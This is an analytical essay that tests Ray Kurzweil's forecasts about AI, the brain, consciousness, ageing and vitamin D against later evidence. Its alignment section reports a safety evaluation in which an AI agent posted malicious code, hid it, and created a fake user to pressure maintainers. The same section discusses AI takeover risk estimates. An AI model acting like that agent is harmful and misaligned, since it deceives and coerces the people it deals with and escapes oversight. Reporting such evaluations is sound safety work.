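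In August 2010, more than a year before Kurzweil used the genome argument against Allen and Greaves, the biologist PZ Myers attacked it in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*. Myers was responding to press reports of a talk. According to them, Kurzweil compressed the roughly 800 million bytes of the human genome to 50 million, assigned half of that to the brain, and concluded that about a million lines of code might simulate it. Myers called the premise "utterly false". He said the genome supplies molecular tools, and the brain takes shape as billions of cells interact with one another and their surroundings. One of his examples was RHEB, a protein only 184 amino acids long. Biologists had to discover its function by experiment, because its effects depend on other proteins and cannot be worked out from its sequence.

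Kurzweil answered that the press had got him wrong. He had said two decades, not one, and he had never proposed to work out the brain from the genome. He used the genome only to rebut people who thought that a comparable system would need trillions of lines of code. He added that the brain is full of repetition, with one cerebellar module occurring about ten billion times and one cortical module about a billion times. (By the time of the 2013 clips, his figure for the neocortex was 300 million.)

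Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*, was not persuaded. He wrote that counting the transistors in a processor does not measure the information in the software that runs on it. Neurons of the same type also differ in shape and connections, and the genome does not specify those differences. Kurzweil's own theory supports Myers here. If people build their hierarchies through experience, and an artificial neocortex has to be taught, then most of what an adult knows is not in the genome. The genome argument may still help in estimating how complicated the learning machinery is at the start.

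Myers's most useful objection is that Kurzweil had no baseline for how much scientists already understand, so nobody can check whether their understanding is growing exponentially. Kurzweil had come close to offering one in a debate at MIT, recorded in KurzweilAI's *Gelernter, Kurzweil debate machine consciousness* (2006). He said that researchers had modelled about 20 of the brain's several hundred regions and would finish within 20 years. Going from 20 regions to 320 takes only four doublings, but the count treats a rough model and a complete one as equal. When an audience member asked how modellers knew they had the right architecture, Kurzweil said that a simulation of the auditory regions performed similarly to human listeners in hearing tests, but he agreed that this didn't prove the simulation perfect.

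The science writer John Horgan made a broader complaint in Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick*, a response to a New York Times article about Kurzweil and his movement. Horgan quoted Kurzweil's claim that the brain is at least 100 million times simpler than it appears, and replied that neuroscientists and geneticists kept finding deeper levels of complexity. His evidence was mostly that few treatments had come from the genome ten years after the first draft, and that drugs for cancer and Alzheimer's disease kept failing. This is a fair reason to distrust quick timetables in medicine, but it is weaker evidence about AI, since engineers may be able to copy a useful principle from the brain long before doctors can repair a brain.

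### Consciousness: a philosophical claim and a forecast

In the clip about human and machine, Big Think asked Kurzweil when a robot becomes so lifelike that it is human. He replied that no scientific test can show that an entity is conscious, because consciousness is subjective and science deals with what observers can check. He predicted that people will nonetheless come to accept some non-biological entities as conscious. Opinion polls could confirm that prediction, but they could not show whether machines feel anything, since most people could be wrong either way.

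Kurzweil had defended both at MIT in 2006 against David Gelernter, a computer scientist at Yale. Kurzweil said nobody could build a "consciousness detector" without putting philosophical assumptions into it. A follower of the philosopher John Searle would make it check for something like brain chemistry, while a follower of Daniel Dennett would make it check for self-reflection. Kurzweil's own rule was to accept an entity as conscious if it convincingly seems so, and he called this a philosophical position, not a scientific one.

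Gelernter agreed that consciousness is subjective and said he knew of no general test for it, but he thought software could almost certainly never produce it. A person can carry out a program's instructions by hand, and he saw no reason why doing so should create a second consciousness. Kurzweil replied that Gelernter was picturing a small program, and that consciousness might emerge in a system as complex as the brain, with 100 trillion connections working at once. Gelernter pointed out that parallelism adds only speed, since one slow processor can do the work of any number of parallel ones if given enough time.

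Kurzweil's better reply was that a neuron is also a machine, one that moves chemicals instead of symbols. If simple mechanical steps can never add up to understanding, then people don't understand anything either. This is a good answer to anyone who objects that the steps are too simple, but it does not prove that the right program is enough for understanding, because the chemistry itself might matter. Gelernter compared the problem to the long search for a substitute for ultramarine, a pigment that painters could once get only from lapis lazuli. Chemists eventually made one, but nobody was justified in assuming beforehand that they would.

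Gelernter's argument about running a program by hand resembles Searle's 1980 Chinese Room thought experiment, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a program's rules, and still does not understand the language. Searle applied the idea to Kurzweil in his 1999 review of *The Age of Spiritual Machines* for The New York Review of Books. He also accused Kurzweil of confusing a simulation with the real thing. A perfect computer simulation of a stomach cannot digest a pizza, and Searle saw no more reason to think a simulated brain would be conscious. Gelernter's example was a simulated rainstorm, in which nobody gets wet. Kurzweil replied to Gelernter that simulated creativity produces real ideas.

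All three examples are correct, and the disagreement is about which of them consciousness resembles. An idea is the same idea whatever produces it, whereas digestion requires something physical to happen to the pizza. In his 1999 reply to Searle, also in The New York Review of Books, Kurzweil tried to avoid the choice by saying he meant "functionally equivalent" re-creations of the brain, like an artificial stomach that really digests. Searle said this phrase hid the problem, because his pocket calculator is functionally equivalent to him in giving the right answers, but not in having the conscious thoughts he has while doing arithmetic.

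Searle accepted that hardware with a different chemistry might be conscious if it had the same causal powers as a brain. He denied only that running a program guarantees those powers. He also admitted that he could not prove that a computer, or even his chair, is not conscious. So his criticism does not refute the claim in the clip, at least for now, though he hoped that scientists would learn how brains cause consciousness, which would give them better grounds for judging machines. When Rodney Brooks, the moderator at MIT, asked both debaters what evidence would change their minds, neither answered.

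Searle said that Kurzweil's prediction that people would accept machines as conscious "misses the point", because any programmer can make a computer print "I am conscious". Searle was not arguing that people would resist. Kurzweil expected machines to win them over by being clever and, he joked at MIT, by getting angry with anyone who doubted them. Even if he is right, people's acceptance will not be evidence that the machines feel anything.

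### The "alien invasion" and the order of events

In the April 2009 clip, Kurzweil tells Big Think that intelligent machines come from within our civilisation and are not "some alien invasion" from Mars. He says people make them to extend their own reach, as they once picked up a stick to reach a higher branch. He argued similarly at MIT that people would enhance their own intelligence, not just create superintelligent machines to compete with them.

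Later in the 2009 clip, Kurzweil describes himself as "optimistic but not sanguine" about technology and recalls that it enabled the killing of 180 million people in the twentieth century. But the existential risk he names is an engineered virus, made by someone with bad intentions who misuses the tools of medicine. He mentions Bill Joy's warning about robotics but never discusses a machine that pursues aims its makers did not intend.

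The reassurance therefore depends on people merging with AI before it surpasses them, or while it does, so that the most capable minds are partly human. If independent machines surpass people first, their human origin offers little protection. Kurzweil's own dates put the machines first, since he expects human-level AI in 2029 and brain gateways in the 2030s or 2040s. He also says in the 2009 clip that machines at the human level will be able to improve their own software. On this timeline, people with ordinary brains would face such machines for at least a few months, and possibly more than a decade.

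Kurzweil could reply that the merger has already begun, since he told O'Keefe that phones are "brain extenders" even though they sit outside the body. But a phone gives its owner answers, not control over what other AI systems do. Even a gateway might not be enough, because with a billion borrowed recognisers the biological part would be only 23% of the total, and the user would have to trust whoever had trained the rest.

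A machine built by people may still pursue goals other than theirs, an objection known as the alignment problem. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and Christiano, who developed a widely used method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, set it out at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. They were discussing AI in general, not Kurzweil. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, quotes Hinton's summary that "being intelligent and wanting what we want" are "two very different things". Developers reward a system for answers that people rate highly, but it can learn to get high ratings without acquiring the goals its developers intended.

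Christiano gave an example from a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. An agent running on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, posted malicious code on the software-sharing site GitHub to complete a task. When the software's maintainers got in its way, it hid what it had done and created a fake user to pressure them. This single test episode shows that an AI can come from within our civilisation and still deceive the people it deals with, though it doesn't show how often this happens elsewhere.

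Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano told the audience there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would make the important decisions on Earth and people could not stop them. He put the chance at about 50% if development continued as fast as possible. A week later he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%. Constantin reports that he was speaking as a private citizen, although he sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. These figures are one expert's judgement, and nobody can measure such a risk directly.

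Hinton also asked how people could supervise something much more intelligent than they are, and compared it to a five-year-old supervising an adult. Kurzweil's merger is a possible answer, because it would make the supervisors more intelligent too. But Christiano's three years end in November 2029, before the decade in which Kurzweil expected the first gateways. Kurzweil and Christiano also differ on whether people can delay these advances. In the 2009 clip, Kurzweil calls the exponential growth of these technologies "inexorable" and leaves open only what people do with them. Christiano wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft, which he thinks would take at least several months.

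## How the forecasts compare with what happened

Big Think credits Kurzweil with "a 35-year track record of accurate predictions" in its speaker note, and that record is one reason people take his dates for AI seriously. But the published scores of his accuracy cover his books, chiefly the forecasts for 2009 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). They give some idea of how well he forecasts, but nobody compiled them to test the predictions in the clips.

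### Scores for the 1999 book

Kurzweil gave his own forecasts the highest scores. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010), he counted 147 predictions for 2009 and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. By "essentially correct" he meant only a few years off, which he thought fair because the book made its forecasts by the decade. The first two groups make up 127 of the 147, or 86%. Earlier in 2010 he had told the blogger Michael Anissimov that the same book contained 108 predictions, of which 102 (94%) were correct or essentially correct. The score evidently depends on how the book's claims are divided into separate predictions.

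John Rennie, a former editor of Scientific American, had only the earlier count when he wrote IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*. He thought most of the predictions had so many loopholes that they "border on the unfalsifiable". In a 2005 talk, for example, Kurzweil said computers would disappear by 2010 because they would be so small. Rennie replied that if Kurzweil meant people would carry smartphones, many people in the audience already had one.

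Rennie also noticed that Kurzweil switched between strict and loose readings of his forecasts. Kurzweil read one strictly when he defended his forecast of displays that project images onto the eye, pointing out that a few existed and that he had never called them common. He had also forecast computers "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", which he could count as correct only by reading the phrase loosely enough to include an iPod clipped to a blouse.

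Kurzweil complained that critics picked out his failures and ignored the rest. To avoid this, Stuart Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, split the forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate them from true to false. Eighteen people offered to help and nine did, according to the second *Assessing Kurzweil* post. They rated 42% of the statements true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. A separate group of volunteers was harsher, rating 30% true and 57% false. The New Atlantis reported that Alex Knapp of Forbes also found most of the 2009 predictions wrong.

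In 2020, Armstrong repeated the exercise with 34 volunteers, who rated 105 statements about 2019. About half of their ratings were an outright "false", and only about a quarter were "true" or "weakly true". The volunteers all agreed on only five statements, which they rated false. All five were about lifelike virtual contact, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images sent to the eye. In the April 2009 clip on virtual reality, Kurzweil was still predicting something similar for about 2019.

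The volunteers who gave these ratings came largely from online forums, and some may not have known which technologies existed. Armstrong thought that even 30% was far better than chance, but nobody knows what chance would be for such varied claims, and he had no other forecaster from 1999 to compare with Kurzweil. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) later used the book as one of five case studies. The most useful remark for judging the clips came from a commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil*, who thought Kurzweil expected too much change in hardware and biology but did much better on software.

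### The claims in the clips

The clips contain fewer forecasts than the book, and several are not yet due. The dates for brain gateways come from interviews Kurzweil gave in the same period.

| Claim | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Near-lifelike virtual reality through eyeglasses | About 2019 | Missed |
| Computers powerful enough to simulate a brain | 2020 | Met on his estimate of the brain, if supercomputers count |
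| Gene treatments that slow, stop and reverse ageing | 2024–2029 | Not achieved |
| Every brain region modelled and simulated | 2029 | Very unlikely to be on time |
| Human-level AI, emotional intelligence included | 2029 | Open, and now plausible |
| Search engines that read for meaning | "Very soon" | Achieved |
| An assistant that answers before the user asks | No date | Partly achieved |
| Gateways from brain to cloud | 2030s or 2040s | Not due, and far beyond present implants |
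| People accept some machines as conscious | "In a few decades" | Opinion divided |
| A billionfold gain in intelligence | 2045 | Not due |
| Vitamin D helps prevent cancer | Stated as fact in 2011 | No significant reduction in a large trial |

Japan's Fugaku supercomputer reached about 4.4 × 10^17 calculations per second in 2020, about 20 times Kurzweil's 2001 estimate of the brain's computing capacity. However, simulating the chemistry of each neuron might require far more computing power than he estimated.

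### AI arrived without a model of the brain

Researchers are a long way from simulating every region of the brain, which Kurzweil told Big Think they would do by 2029. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the wiring diagram of a whole adult fruit fly brain, with about 140,000 neurons. In April 2025 another consortium, MICrONS, published the wiring of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with roughly half a billion connections.

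A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, some 600,000 times as many as the fly's. Closing that gap takes a little over 19 doublings, so even if the largest complete map doubled in size every year, a human one would not arrive until around 2044. Kurzweil could fairly object that he promised working models of each region, and that understanding how a region works doesn't require mapping every connection. A complete map also doesn't guarantee a working model. Biologists published the wiring of a roundworm with 302 neurons in 1986, and decades later they still could not fully simulate the animal.

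Little of the software in today's language models came from the reverse engineering of the brain that Kurzweil relied on in the clips. The brain's influence on them is mostly old. The models consist of artificial neurons, simple units that add up weighted inputs, an idea that goes back to a 1943 paper by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts. Studies of the visual cortex in the 1950s and 1960s later influenced image-recognition networks. Google researchers working on machine translation introduced the transformer, the design behind most language models, in 2017. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, describe such models as systems that learn from the statistics of language and from feedback.

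In the clips, Kurzweil expected one research programme to produce both human-level AI and the knowledge needed to connect people to it. AI developers have largely done without that knowledge, but building a gateway into the neocortex still requires it. Fast progress in AI is therefore only weak evidence that the gateways he forecast will arrive on time, unless AI systems greatly speed up neuroscience.

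### Human-level AI and the Kapor bet

Kurzweil's 2029 date for human-level AI looks much more plausible now than it did in 2009. AI systems write most kinds of software, answer expert questions in nearly every field and have settled open problems in mathematics, including the hundreds of results that Christiano cited. If "human-level" meant outdoing most people at most written intellectual work, AI has arguably reached it already, but the standard in the clip also includes emotional intelligence.

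There is no agreed test for all of that, but Kurzweil has bet on a narrower one. In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet that no machine would pass a Turing test by 2029, and Kurzweil took the other side. The $20,000 stake goes to a charity of the winner's choice, and the Long Now Foundation administers the bet.

Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, gives the rules. Three judges each interview one computer and three people by text, for two hours per candidate, which makes 24 hours of interviews in a trial. The computer must then meet two conditions:

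- At least two of the three judges take it for a human.
- The judges rank all four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank is at least as high as the median ranks of two of the three people.

A computer that imitates people so well that the judges rank the four candidates at random would meet the ranking condition in only 9 trials out of 16, or 56%. Its median rank would be 3 or 4 in half the trials, which is always enough. A median of 2 is enough only if two of the people have medians of 2 or lower, which happens in another 1/16 of trials. The rules call for at least three trials in a session but do not specify how many the computer must pass, so the committee running the test may have to decide.

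People have already claimed that programs passed the Turing test ahead of Kurzweil's forecast. In 2014 the University of Reading announced that a program called Eugene Goostman had passed because 33% of judges took it for human. It posed as a 13-year-old writing in a second language, and the chats lasted five minutes. Long Now's *How Hard Should the Turing Test Be* quotes Kurzweil's complaint that the program lost track of the conversation and repeated itself word for word. He did not claim that his forecast had come true, and said he expected a long period of disputed passes.

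Jones and Bergen's evidence is much stronger. In their first two studies, which covered 1,023 games, an interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system at the same time for up to five minutes, then decided which was human. The researchers told some of the models to play an introverted young person who knew internet slang. When GPT-4.5 played this role, interrogators judged it to be the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the real person. Without the role, they chose it only 36% of the time.

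The researchers also ran a version with 15-minute chats and 205 participants, in which interrogators chose GPT-5 over the human 59% of the time (Dolan, 2026, *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*). GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4.5, so the drop from 73% does not show that extra time helped interrogators. The open model LLaMa-3.1-405B gives a better comparison because the researchers tested it both times on paid online participants. Its score fell from 65% to 56%, which hints that longer conversations help interrogators slightly, though the score is still above half.

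Interviews in the bet are eight times as long, at two hours, and the committee can choose expert judges. Jones and Bergen found that interrogators did best when they typed something strange or tried to make the model ignore its instructions, but most participants made small talk instead. A prepared judge with two hours would presumably do better, although developers have until the end of 2029 to improve their models.

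The study also has some bearing on emotional intelligence. Interrogators asked about feelings, opinions, humour or experiences in half of the games, and questions about human experiences were among the least effective ways of spotting the machine. Models can evidently talk about emotions convincingly for a few minutes, but a chat with a stranger can't test whether they could support a grieving friend over several months.

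A win for Kurzweil would not prove that the machine met the standard in his clip. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen argues that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness" rather than intelligence, since the models did well partly by making human mistakes. A computer that answered every question correctly would be recognizable as a machine. AI researchers largely stopped using the test as a formal benchmark years ago, according to CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026).

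The bet remains open. *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020) is a question on the forecasting site Metaculus. In an undated reading, 525 forecasters gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning.

### Assistants and implants

In the clip on the computer as assistant, Kurzweil predicted that search engines would soon read documents for their meaning instead of matching keywords, and language models now do this routinely. His example was IBM's Watson, which he expected to read all the medical literature and become an expert diagnostician. But IBM agreed to sell much of its Watson Health business in 2022, and the breakthrough came from other systems.

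Kurzweil also expected the assistant to listen to its user's conversations and answer questions before the user thought of them. Some products do part of this, such as ChatGPT Pulse, which OpenAI launched in September 2025. It researches topics overnight based on a user's earlier chats and presents the results in the morning. Most people still type a question first, perhaps partly because they don't want a company to hear everything they say.

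Brain–computer interfaces have much further to go. In 2023, teams at Stanford University and the University of California, San Francisco decoded the attempted speech of paralysed people at 62 and 78 words a minute. Neuralink placed its first implant in a person in January 2024, and he used it to move a cursor. These results are medically valuable, but the devices read signals for movement and do not add anything resembling new neocortex.

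Neuralink's implant had 1,024 electrodes, or one for about every 290,000 pattern recognisers in Kurzweil's theory. A surgical robot had to insert them, whereas the bloodstream devices Kurzweil forecast would need no surgery. Kurzweil now advises the interface company Subsense, so he has a professional interest in the field.

### Whether people accept machines as conscious

Kurzweil told Big Think that people would generally come to accept AI systems as sentient. Opinion has started to move in that direction, but it is still well short of general acceptance. In a 2023 survey by the Sentience Institute, a US research group, about one in five American adults said that some AI systems were already sentient.

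Specialists disagree too. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, expects that many researchers, perhaps most, will soon regard AI systems as "serious consciousness candidates". Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, says that AIs are not conscious and must stay that way. He fears that believing AIs are conscious would upset political and ethical frameworks.

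The disagreement now affects company policy. Business Standard reported in *Can AI 'feel' pain? Anthropic bans 'cruel' behaviour towards its models* (October 2026) that Anthropic would forbid "sustained and needless" cruelty to its models from 12 November. The rule covers only extreme cases, and Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether the models have any moral status. TechSpot reported Suleyman's reply in *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings, but Microsoft's AI chief thinks that's a dangerous mistake* (December 2026). He thinks models trained to believe their welfare matters will be very hard to control.

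Anthropic's rule is a precaution, so it doesn't count as acceptance in Kurzweil's sense. Still, a large company now restricts its customers partly because its software might matter morally, which is a step in the direction he predicted. Suleyman warns about what would happen if people believed machines were conscious, and his warning would have some merit even if they were right.

### Vitamin D, the claim with a controlled test

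In the 2011 supplements clip, Kurzweil told Big Think that there was "a consensus" that vitamin D "really does help prevent cancer and other diseases." Kurzweil was describing existing evidence. The VITAL trial, which would test the claim, began recruiting that November.

*Prevention of Advanced Cancer by Vitamin D3 Supplementation* describes a trial of 25,871 American men aged 50 or over and women aged 55 or over, with no history of cancer apart from some skin cancers. The researchers randomly gave each person vitamin D (2,000 international units a day) or a placebo, and separately omega-3 or a placebo, so that one trial could test both. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew who was taking what. The treatment lasted a median of 5.3 years.

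*Critical Appraisal of Large Vitamin D Randomized Controlled Trials* reports that invasive cancer developed in 793 of the 12,927 people on vitamin D (6.1%) and 824 of the 12,944 on placebo (6.4%). The hazard ratio, which compares the rates in the two groups, was 0.96, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.88 to 1.06, so the results fit anything from a 12% reduction to a 6% increase in the cancer rate.

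Some other findings are more favorable to Kurzweil. Deaths from cancer were 17% lower on vitamin D, although chance could explain the difference (confidence interval 0.67 to 1.02). According to *Controversies in Vitamin D*, the reduction in deaths became significant once researchers left out the first two years, and among people with a body mass index below 25, those on vitamin D had significantly fewer cancers. But examining many subgroups will turn up some differences by chance. When researchers looked at 17 types of cancer separately, uterine cancer stood out, with more cases on vitamin D (35) than on placebo (20).

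VITAL also could not show much about people with vitamin D deficiency. *Effect of Vitamin D3 Supplements on Development of Advanced Cancer* notes that participants were not deficient on average, and that 43% were already taking a permitted lower dose. Supplements could still help deficient people or reduce deaths. Kurzweil's broad statement to a general audience went well beyond the evidence, and the best test since then gives it little support.

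### What Kurzweil forecasts now

Kurzweil has kept his two main dates, with human-level AI around 2029 and the merger with AI by 2045. He repeated them in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), and according to *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*, a Hungarian news report published by itmania.hu in September 2026, he still holds to them. But he now speaks of a millionfold increase in human intelligence, whereas in the 2009 clip he spoke of a billionfold increase for the whole "human machine civilization".

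The two figures may not measure quite the same thing. If they do, Kurzweil has cut his forecast by a factor of a thousand without changing the date. A millionfold gain between 2009 and 2045 requires a doubling about every 22 months, which is close to the measured rate for AI chips.

Kurzweil still offers almost the same reassurance about machines that he gave Big Think in 2009. In November 2026 he told Fortune that AI "did not come from Mars" and that people expand who they are by building it. Fortune's package also used "singularity" more loosely than he does. In *Welcome to the singularity*, Kahn (2026) reports that Silicon Valley leaders believe AI already drives change faster than people can keep up with. Even if they are right, that would not mean Kurzweil's singularity had come 19 years early, because change could be that fast without anything like a millionfold gain.

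Kurzweil's forecast for ageing has moved beyond the 2029 limit he set in the 2009 clip. Hopewell (2026), in *Legendary futurist predicts the 'end of ageing'*, reports him saying that ageing could become reversible within about a decade, or by roughly 2036.
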